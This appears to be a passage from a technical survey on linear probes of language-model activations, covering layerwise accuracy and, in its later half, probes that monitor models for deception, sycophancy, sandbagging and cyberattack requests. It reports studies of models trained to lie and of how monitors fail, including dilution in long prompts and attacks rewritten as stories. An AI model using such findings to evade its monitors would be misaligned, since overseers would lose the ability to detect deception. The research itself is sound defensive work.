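The jumping point is the first layer where accuracy is at least 10% higher than at the layer before. It can miss gradual improvement, since a rise from 50% to 90% in ten equal steps never gains 10% in any one step. The converging point is meant to mark where accuracy levels off. However, the printed formula picks the last layer with a change under 3%, which on most curves is at or near the output. Jin and colleagues report early converging points for several tasks, so they probably used a different rule.

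The table gives accuracy in LLaMA-7B, in per cent, for seven of the datasets.

| Dataset | First layer | 25% depth | 50% | 67% | 83% | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 48.7 | 93.0 | 99.7 | 99.5 | 99.3 | 99.3 |
| IMDb | 73.0 | 91.4 | 94.1 | 93.9 | 93.9 | 94.4 |
| HateEval | 72.5 | 80.6 | 80.5 | 79.5 | 79.8 | 83.1 |
| CommonClaim | 74.0 | 73.6 | 75.3 | 74.4 | 73.4 | 74.3 |
| Counterfact | 49.3 | 68.4 | 79.7 | 77.5 | 74.4 | 73.9 |
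| StrategyQA | 58.4 | 65.7 | 74.0 | 72.9 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| Coinflip | 54.5 | 61.5 | 91.5 | 90.0 | 88.0 | 81.5 |

Jin and colleagues classify Counterfact, StrategyQA and Coinflip as complex and the rest as easy. The complex tasks need more layers than Cities or IMDb, but accuracy on all three peaks halfway through the network and is 6 to 10 points lower at the last layer.

The link between complexity and depth is also partly circular, because Jin and colleagues' final grouping of the datasets by complexity follows the probe results. They first ranked the datasets by how accurately another model, LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, answered the questions directly, but the final groups don't match that ranking. They class StrategyQA as complex and CommonClaim and Sarcasm as easy, although the model was right on 70% of StrategyQA, compared with 56% of CommonClaim and 66% of Sarcasm.

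Probes on CommonClaim improve over the first half of the layers, even though their accuracy stays flat. Jin and colleagues conclude from the flat curve that the models already grasp the task in shallow layers. But the F1 score, which is close to zero when a probe finds almost none of the positive examples, rose from 0.03 at the first layer to 0.48 halfway through, and AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.74. The first-layer probe reached 74% accuracy by giving the more common answer almost every time.

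Probe scores generally peaked higher in larger models and levelled off at a smaller fraction of the model's depth. A quarter of the way through the layers, the AUROC on Cities was 0.63 in the 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen and 0.95 in the 14-billion one. That point is layer 6 in the smaller model and layer 10 in the larger one, so a larger model can level off earlier in relative depth but after more layers. On Coinflip, however, the best reported score was higher in LLaMA-7B (91.5%) than in LLaMA-13B (82.5%), though the dataset has only 500 questions.

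### The order of information in addition

Datasets about cities and sarcasm differ in many ways besides complexity. Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, avoided this problem by probing for different pieces of information within one task. The probes read the last token of prompts such as "Calculate: 45 + 23 = " at each of the 32 layers of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct.

Probes could decode the form of the expression first. By layer 14, probes trained on two-digit sums could tell almost perfectly whether the larger number in a four-digit sum came first, came second or was added to itself. Probes that detect whether a column produces a carry, and probes that identify which of ten neighbouring totals is correct, approached 100% accuracy at layer 19. Probes for the individual digits of the total became reliable only after about layer 25 to 28. Yan also applied the model's output layer to intermediate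 activations and found that the correct answer token first became the top-ranked token between layers 23 and 31.

Yan interprets this order as a sequence from structure to calculation to digits to output. But the late position of the digits is doubtful. One task at layer 19 was to distinguish totals from 500 to 509, which differ only in their last digit, so the last digit must already be readable there, at least for those totals. The probes for totals had 4,000 examples for ten classes, while the digit probes had 1,000. Since every probe trained for 10 epochs, the digit probes received about a quarter as many updates if the batch size was the same. They may have needed a deeper layer because they had less training, not because the model computes the digits later.

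Some curves also fell after their peak. For example, accuracy on carries into the hundreds place peaked around layers 19 and 20, then dipped and partly recovered.

### Disagreement about the middle layers

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) made the broadest case for middle layers in *Layer by Layer*. They scored every layer of several language models on 32 tasks that involve classifying, grouping or ranking texts by their activations, so not all of the scores come from linear probes. In nearly every task some intermediate layer beat the last one, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle. Choosing the best of many layers after seeing the scores favors the intermediate layers, but probably not by as much as 16%.

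*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found almost the opposite in the middle layers of newer models, including Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. On classification and retrieval tasks from the same benchmark, scores rose, dipped at around 40% to 60% of the depth, and then recovered. The best layer was usually among the last few, though not always the final one. Skean (2025), in a talk on *Layer by Layer*, advised testing layers between 20% and 70% of the depth, which would miss many of these peaks.

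According to both studies, the final layer is an unreliable default, but the best alternative varies by model. *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025) found that, even within the GPT-2 family, accuracy rose towards the last layers of gpt2-medium but peaked earlier in the smaller distilgpt2. *Do LLMs differentiate linguistic traits internally?* (2026) notes that the pattern of accuracy across layers also varies with the method of analysis.

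*Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models* (Bouwens, 2026) fitted 128 probes to the layers of four instruction-tuned models to predict which of 16 kinds of task a prompt belongs to. The probes could identify some categories, such as spatial navigation and logical reasoning, at earlier layers than others. This is consistent with concept depth, because recognising a logic problem is much easier than solving it. Accuracy fell in the late layers of Mistral-7B, but not in those of every model tested.

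The finer ordering of the categories depended heavily on preprocessing. Bouwens standardised the activations by default. The resulting ordering had a rank correlation of only 0.287 with the ordering from raw activations, and 0.101 with the ordering obtained by scaling each example to the same length. Some of this instability may be chance, since there were 215 prompts, or about 13 per category. Bouwens therefore compares only early, middle and late phases.

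### Why accuracy might fall near the output

One explanation is that the last layers specialise in predicting the next token, so they may overwrite information that no longer helps with that prediction. Yan's results fit this explanation, because the carries became harder to read shortly before the answer token reached the top rank.

Skean and colleagues compared image models and concluded that autoregressive training, in which a model learns to predict each piece of its input from the pieces before it, causes accuracy to peak in the middle layers. Accuracy on ImageNet classes peaked in the middle of AIM, which predicts image patches in order, much as a language model predicts tokens. It rose to the last layer in ViT, BEiT, DINOv2 and MAE, which aren't autoregressive. But these models differ in other ways too, and BERT also did best at an intermediate layer, even though it learns to fill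 in hidden words using the text on both sides. The training task seems to matter, but autoregression can't be the whole explanation.

Accuracy may also drop because attention moves the information to later tokens, where a probe that reads only one position would miss it. But copying alone can't explain a drop, because the residual stream keeps the original unless a later layer cancels or obscures it. Probing every position at every layer for the same label would test this directly, but none of these studies reports doing so.

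Existing evidence shows only that token position matters. Rizwan and colleagues found that performance on a test of paraphrases dipped in the middle layers when they averaged the activations over all tokens, but mostly stayed flat or rose slowly there when they used only the last token. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict, before a model began to answer, whether it would solve a problem. On one set of mathematics problems, the best position was the last token for gpt-oss-20b but four tokens earlier for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

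The information could also remain but take a nonlinear form, in which case a probe with a hidden layer should stay accurate where a linear one declines. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, compared the two kinds of probe on Gemma-2-9B after inserting an error into the model's written reasoning. In layers 10 to 30 of 42, the nonlinear probe better predicted whether the model would follow the error to a wrong answer. This gap would lower a linear probe's accuracy in the middle layers rather than the last ones.

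Lugoloobi and colleagues also suggest that a signal became nonlinear, but across levels of reasoning effort rather than layers. At the highest level, the nonlinear probe had an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.64 for the linear probe. This advantage comes entirely from a test set of 30 competition problems, about two of which the model failed. The linear probe did better on the two larger datasets in the average.

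Finally, the late probe may fit badly, for instance because a few extreme coordinates slow its training. Jin and colleagues' results include a clear example, although in an early layer. On the STSA film reviews, the LLaMA-7B probe at 25% depth had an accuracy of 51.3% but an AUROC of 0.913. It ranked the reviews well but had its threshold in the wrong place, and its F1 score was about what it would get by calling every review positive. Someone who looked only at accuracy would conclude that sentiment was unreadable at that layer.

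A misplaced threshold doesn't explain the late drops in the same model, because AUROC fell as well. From halfway through the network to the last layer, it dropped from 0.977 to 0.900 on Coinflip, from 0.894 to 0.818 on Counterfact and from 0.827 to 0.744 on StrategyQA. Undertraining or overfitting could still be responsible. An experimenter could rule them out by tuning each layer's probe and fitting it to convergence, as Johny and Sankoorikal did for each encoder, and checking that the drop persists with more examples. This is the easiest of the four explanations to test, so it makes sense to test it first. Specialisation has the most evidence so far, but that evidence comes mainly from comparing different models.

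### Cues in the words themselves

At the embedding, before any attention, a token's vector depends only on the token and perhaps its position. If a probe averages the embeddings $e_1,\dots,e_T$ of a text and position plays no part, its score is

$$w^\top\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t\right) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w^\top e_t.$$

Each word adds a fixed amount to the probe's score, regardless of the words around it. High accuracy at this layer therefore means that individual words are enough to predict the label, and the same words may explain much of the accuracy at deeper layers.

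Probes can probably classify HateEval tweets largely from individual words, because hateful tweets often contain recognisable ones. AUROC in LLaMA-7B was already 0.81 at the first layer, compared with 0.91 at the last, although Jin and colleagues' first layer includes one round of attention and so isn't a pure embedding baseline. In Cities, the label depends on a combination of words, since "Japan" makes a statement true after "Tokyo" and false after "Zagreb". The probe did no better than guessing on Cities at the first layer.

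If a probe reads only the last token, a low score at the embedding does not rule out word cues. Yan's prompts always end with the same token, so that token's embedding contains nothing about the numbers. A classifier based on word counts is a better baseline here. Lugoloobi and colleagues used one when predicting how difficult people find mathematics problems. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the human ratings, while predictions from the activations of Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 0.87. Only the difference between these scores is evidence that the activations contain information beyond vocabulary.

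A word's identity can remain decodable deep in the network. Rizwan and colleagues trained linear probes to identify the token at each position. Accuracy was highest in the earliest layers, lowest around the middle, and partly recovered in later layers. Probes on late layers may therefore still be able to predict a word's grammatical category from its identity, a shortcut that *Beyond Decodability* (2026) also warns about.

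### What a plateau leaves open

Probe accuracy rises at the layer where a label becomes linearly readable. The model may have computed the label earlier in a nonlinear form, or at another token before attention copied it over. Once the label is in the residual stream, it can remain readable through many layers that neither change nor use it.

*The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) shows that a flat accuracy curve can reveal little about processing. The study gave 14 language models 19 opening instructions in five categories, and trained probes to predict the category from how the activations changed relative to a baseline instruction. Accuracy was above 85% at every layer and averaged 97.8%. But CKA, the similarity measure based on pairs of examples, showed that the instructions substantially rearranged the activations only at particular layers. The probes may also have memorised the 19 instructions,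 unless the study kept all 100 examples of each instruction on the same side of each train-test split.

To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers have to change the activations and see whether its behaviour changes. Jia and Mu tested how Gemma-2-9B responds to errors in its reasoning this way. They trained a linear probe at layer 21 to predict whether the model would follow an error, then added the probe's direction to the residual stream at various strengths while the model wrote. Over 11,556 generations, this didn't reliably change how the model responded. Using eight probe directions at once had more effect, but even the strongest setting changed only 14 of the 57 responses in which the model had followed the error. The model may still use this information in a way that adding a vector can't control, but the probe's accuracy alone doesn't show that it does.

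## What a converged probe guarantees when it monitors a language model

People who monitor a language model with a probe mainly want to predict bad behaviour, so it matters less whether the model uses the property the probe detects. Developers train such probes to flag things like lies or requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes take little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations. But they also run on conversations unlike their training data, and convergence doesn't guarantee any level of accuracy on those.

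### How a converged probe can learn the wrong feature

Suppose that one coordinate of a layer is $a$ when the model lies and $-a$ when it is honest. Another is $b$ when the prompt sets up a role-play and $-b$ when it doesn't. If every lie in the training data comes from a role-play and every honest answer from an ordinary question, the two coordinates always have the same sign. Each example then pushes the two weights in the same proportion, and gradient descent from zero gives

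$$w = c\,(a,b),$$

where $c$ is positive and grows during training. A lie told outside a role-play has activations $(a,-b)$, so its score is

$$w^\top h = c\,(a^2-b^2).$$

With $a=1$ and $b=2$, the score is $-3c$. The probe classifies the lie as honest, and further training only increases its confidence. Its accuracy on held-out examples from the same source is still 100%. Standardising would make the two coordinates the same size, but the score would then be zero and the probe couldn't classify the lie.

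*Rift* (2026) trained a probe on a small Qwen model's lies about history, and the probe had a perfect AUROC on lies about geography and science. But in all three subjects, every lie came from a prompt that began "Let's play a fiction game", and every honest answer followed a short, direct question. The probe may therefore have learned to recognise the template, as the paper acknowledges.

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tested two existing methods of reading truth from activations on LLaMA 30b, the model named in their post *Still no lie detector for LLMs*. Probes that could distinguish true statements from false ones still misclassified negated versions of the same statements. Negating a statement reverses its truth but keeps most of its words, so these probes had probably learned a feature that merely correlated with truth in their training data.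 The paper also argues that such methods are unlikely to measure a model's beliefs, even if it has them.

### Deception probes

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues introduced a design that many later studies copy. They gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct the same simple factual statements under two instructions, one to be honest and one to be deceptive. They cut off the end of each statement, so that it could still turn out true or false, and trained a logistic regression to predict from the remaining tokens which instruction the model had received. The probe used activations from layer 22 of 80. Its score for a new response is the average of its scores on the response's tokens.

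The probe transferred well to tests in which the model lied for a reason. Its AUROC was above 0.96 when the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations, and 0.964 when it played characters with a motive to lie.

A monitor also needs a threshold, and AUROC doesn't depend on one. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported catching at least 96% of deceptive responses with a false alarm rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found an apparent error in the code that set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2%.

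Even a 1% false alarm rate can be too high when lies are rare. If one response in 10,000 is deceptive, a million responses would include about 100 deceptive ones. A probe with the corrected detection rate would catch about 73 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies the same design to the smaller Gemma 2 9B, using ten test sets. It compares the original pair of instructions with pairs written for particular kinds of deception, such as lying under pressure. The table gives AUROC for four of the sets and the average of all ten.

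| Test set | Original instructions | Best specific instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Persuading someone of a falsehood | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Writing disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Known facts, under pressure to lie | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten | 0.689 | 0.797 |

Probes trained directly on examples from each test set scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. A linear function could therefore separate honest from deceptive responses in nearly every set, but the transferred probe had learned a different function. On known facts it did worse than guessing, because it tended to score honest answers higher than deceptive ones.

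The scores in the last column are biased upward because Natarajan and colleagues chose the best instructions for each set after seeing the test scores. When they chose a single pair of instructions using 150 held-out examples from three of the sets, the average was 0.721. The choice of instructions, which determines what the training examples contrast, explained 70.6% of the variation between 2,000 probes, while the choice among three layers explained 2.7%.

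Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute trained 13 models to lie, starting from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. Some of the trained models, for example, believed that the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. To check that the denials were lies, the researchers kept only responses where the model's written reasoning revealed the belief.

Each model had its own probe, which followed Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' design. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.50. The median was 0.85 when a prompt told the original models to lie, but only 0.52 on the models trained to lie. AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. The probes still tended to rank lies above honest answers, but a threshold set on ordinary chats no longer separated them.

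The probes also did badly when a prompt, rather than training, made the model keep the secret about gender, so the kind of lie seems to matter as well as how the model came to tell it. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may still help as one auditing tool among several.

*Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) shows that some language models can reliably mislead without stating anything false. A probe trained to recognise false statements has no examples of this kind of deception to learn from.

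### When the training data can't choose the layer

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) compared probes for three behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) and awareness of high stakes (that a conversation could have serious consequences). For each behaviour, they chose the layer with the highest cross-validated AUROC on the training data, which was layer 12 of 32 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for high stakes.

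Bajwa and Poesio suggest that more complex behaviours become readable later. For deception, however, every layer from 11 to 20 scored at least 0.996. These scores were so close to the maximum that they barely helped predict which of these layers would transfer best.

The table shows results for logistic regression probes that average over tokens. The detection rate is the share of positive examples caught at a 1% false alarm rate. Bajwa and Poesio don't report it for two of the test sets, which had too few negative examples.

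| Behaviour | Test data | AUROC | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Same source as training | 1.000 | – |
| Deception | AI Liar | 0.974 | – |
| Deception | Roleplaying | 0.706 | 7.8% |
| High stakes | Same source as training | 0.993 | 86.2% |
| High stakes | Real conversations | 0.774 | 5.1% |
| Sycophancy | Same source as training | 0.970 | 79.0% |
| Sycophancy | Arithmetic | 0.825 | 4.6% |

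The high-stakes probe missed about 95% of the cases at a 1% false alarm rate, despite an AUROC of 0.774. The best sycophancy probe, which read only the last token, caught 20% of cases on arithmetic.

Of the two deception tests, AI Liar resembles the training data more closely. Its honest and deceptive versions contain the same answer, and only the scenario makes it a lie. The training pairs likewise differ only in the instruction. In Roleplaying, the honest and deceptive answers differ.

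Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe scored 0.964 on Roleplaying, 0.258 higher than Bajwa and Poesio's. Bajwa and Poesio think the most plausible reason is that the probe was used on a larger model, but scale may not explain such a wide gap. In earlier work they cite, the same kind of high-stakes probe scored 0.887 on an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.916 on a 70-billion-parameter one, a difference of 0.029. The studies also differ in other ways, including the relative depth of the layer.

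### Learning the corpus instead of the skill

Probes also fail on new data in areas other than safety. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) trained probes to grade the proficiency of foreign-language learners. They used 6,049 texts in seven languages from nine collections, and fitted five kinds of probe to every fifth layer of seven models.

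The probes' average weighted kappa was 0.587 when the training and test texts came from the same mixture of collections, but 0.379 when the test texts came from a collection left out of training. A baseline that used only text, sentence and word length fell from 0.446 to 0.336, so the probes' lead over it shrank from 0.141 to 0.043.

A probe can use shortcuts in the collections. For example, only two of the 806 Italian texts are above intermediate level, so a probe can rule out the higher grades by detecting Italian, without measuring the quality of the writing. Part of the drop may also come from the scoring, because kappa tends to be lower when the grades vary less, as they do within some of the single collections.

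Middle layers gave the best results on familiar collections. On unfamiliar ones, the best model and probe type changed irregularly from layer to layer. The combination that scored highest could easily have done so by chance, and Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan decline to say which model represents proficiency best.

### Evidence for a general truth direction

Some probes transfer to datasets they were not trained on. *How well do truth probes generalise?* (2024) reports results for about 1,500 linear probes on Llama-2-13b-chat, covering eight fitting methods, 18 datasets and ten layers. Among probes from layer 13 onwards, 36% recovered more than 80% of the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the new dataset. The best recovered 92.8% on average.

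These percentages are higher than the underlying accuracy. If a probe trained on a two-choice dataset reaches 95% accuracy, recovering 80% of that means 76% accuracy, and guessing would recover 53%. Still, this is far better transfer than unrelated shortcuts would give.

One method takes the difference between the average activations for true and false examples, then corrects for correlations between coordinates. It did better on the dataset it was fit to but worse on others. Like whitening, the correction amplifies low-variance directions, which may be specific to one dataset. Logistic regression also learns those directions late in training, so training for longer could also make a probe do worse on other datasets, though the study didn't test this.

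*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes for five types of truth transferred well to one another in Llama-3.3-70B. A probe trained on one unusual kind of lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on those five types, meaning it ranked most pairs of true and false statements in the wrong order. A probe trained on all the domains together did well on each of them, so they share a direction, but training on a narrow dataset may not find it. This result doesn't show whether the shared direction also works on domains left out of training, which matters more for a monitor.

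### Training with a handful of positive examples

A developer might have thousands of honest responses but only a few confirmed lies, which makes it difficult to train a probe on varied examples of lying. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) simulated this shortage in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, using two tasks, spam detection on Gemma-2-9b and dishonesty under pressure on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

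With 1 to 10 positive examples, training on every available negative example (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty) instead of a balanced set raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for honesty. These averages cover the five best types of probe. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains shrank to 0.000 for spam and 0.007 for honesty.

The gains didn't clearly carry over to new data. When Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the email probes on spam text messages, the extra negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered the detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate by 3.1 percentage points.

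A language model also wrote extra spam for training, in the style of the real examples. Doubling the number of positives with these generated messages helped about as much as doubling it with real ones. At 10 or 20 times the original number, performance generally got worse, probably because the probes learned the style of the generated messages. With so many extra examples, a training curve might look healthier even though the probe was learning the wrong thing.

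Tyagi and Heimersheim kept no validation set for their main results, reasoning that someone with so few positives couldn't spare any. Without one, they lacked the usual check on a training curve. A linear probe with thousands of coordinates can probably separate a few positives from 1,750 negatives perfectly, so the training loss would fall whether or not the probe had learned anything general.

Holding out a few positives for validation would help very little. With three, the detection rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. AUROC is smoother but still noisy. With plenty of negatives, it is roughly the average share of negatives that each positive outscores. If that share has a standard deviation of 0.2 across positives, the standard error with three positives is $0.2/\sqrt3$, or about 0.12. This is more than twice the gain from adding all the negatives, so a rise or fall in the validation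 curve could easily be chance.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also used cross-validation to tune the penalty on the weights, but with a separate pool of examples that they didn't count towards the 1 to 10. Someone with only ten positives in total couldn't do this. It is safer to fix the penalty in advance and run a convex solver until it converges, as with the logistic regression probes here, so there is no stopping point to choose. You can still measure the false alarm rate on held-out negatives, but the detection rate stays uncertain until you have more positives.

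### Probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes to flag requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained for 1,000 epochs on 3,175 examples and saw little or no overfitting on validation data. But neither the training nor the validation data contained very long prompts, such as an attack request attached to whole repositories of code.

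The table gives error rates in per cent. The first two probes are linear and are trained the same way. One averages its scores over all tokens, while the other takes the highest value of a moving average of its scores. Attention probes learn which tokens to weight most heavily.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 |
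| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 13.6 |
| Attention | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Attention, highest 10-token window | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 |

Averaging fails on long prompts because it dilutes the attack. If $m$ of the $n$ tokens belong to the attack, and the attack tokens score $s_a$ and the rest $s_b$, the average is

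$$\frac{m}{n}s_a + \left(1-\frac{m}{n}\right)s_b.$$

If a prompt contains 200 attack tokens that each score 10, and its harmless tokens each score −1, the average score is 4.5 in a prompt of 400 tokens but −0.998 in one of 900,000. Using the maximum score avoids this dilution, but then a single high-scoring harmless token can cause a false alarm. A linear probe that averages scores and one that takes the maximum would have the same training curve, so we couldn't predict either failure from the curve.

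Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but at 22 times the training cost. The probe that uses its highest-scoring 10-token window did almost as well after training only on short prompts. Other changes in the input were harder to handle. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attack requests as stories, this probe missed 42.5% of them and the prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.7%.

The lack of overfitting may partly reflect undertraining. Kramár and colleagues used a variant of Adam with a learning rate of 0.0001, so 1,000 steps could move each weight by only about 0.1. On 12 public datasets, their linear probes had a median AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.944 for logistic regression in earlier work. They attribute the gap to training settings tuned for much larger probes. But undertraining doesn't explain the failure on long prompts, because the ordinary attention probe failed there too.

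Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random seeds and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. They compared designs by a weighted average of the error rates, in which false alarms on ordinary requests counted ten times as much as missed attacks. Selecting the seed by validation loss lowered the test error by 0.008 on average. The choice of design mattered more. The median seed had an error of 0.064 for the averaging linear probe and 0.027 for the 10-token window.

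Seeds made little difference to the averaging linear probe, as we would expect with a convex loss, and its best test error was 0.061. With the highest moving average, the median test error across seeds was 0.084 and the best was 0.047, so small differences between the trained weights probably mattered much more when a few tokens could determine the result. The seed with the lowest validation loss had a test error of 0.086, slightly worse than the median. The validation data weren't similar enough to the test data to identify a good seed.

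A probe can also pass uncertain cases to a language model. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the probe's score. Their system treats prompts that score below the lower threshold as harmless and those above the upper one as attacks, and it sends the rest to Gemini. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini gave a lower error than using the probe or Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, although the error bars are wide. Another setting beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost.

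Google has since deployed cyberattack probes for Gemini that were informed by this work. Referring uncertain cases to a second model makes good use of a probe that takes little compute, on the kinds of input its developers have tested. It protects less well on unfamiliar input, because an attack that the probe confidently scores as harmless never reaches the second model.
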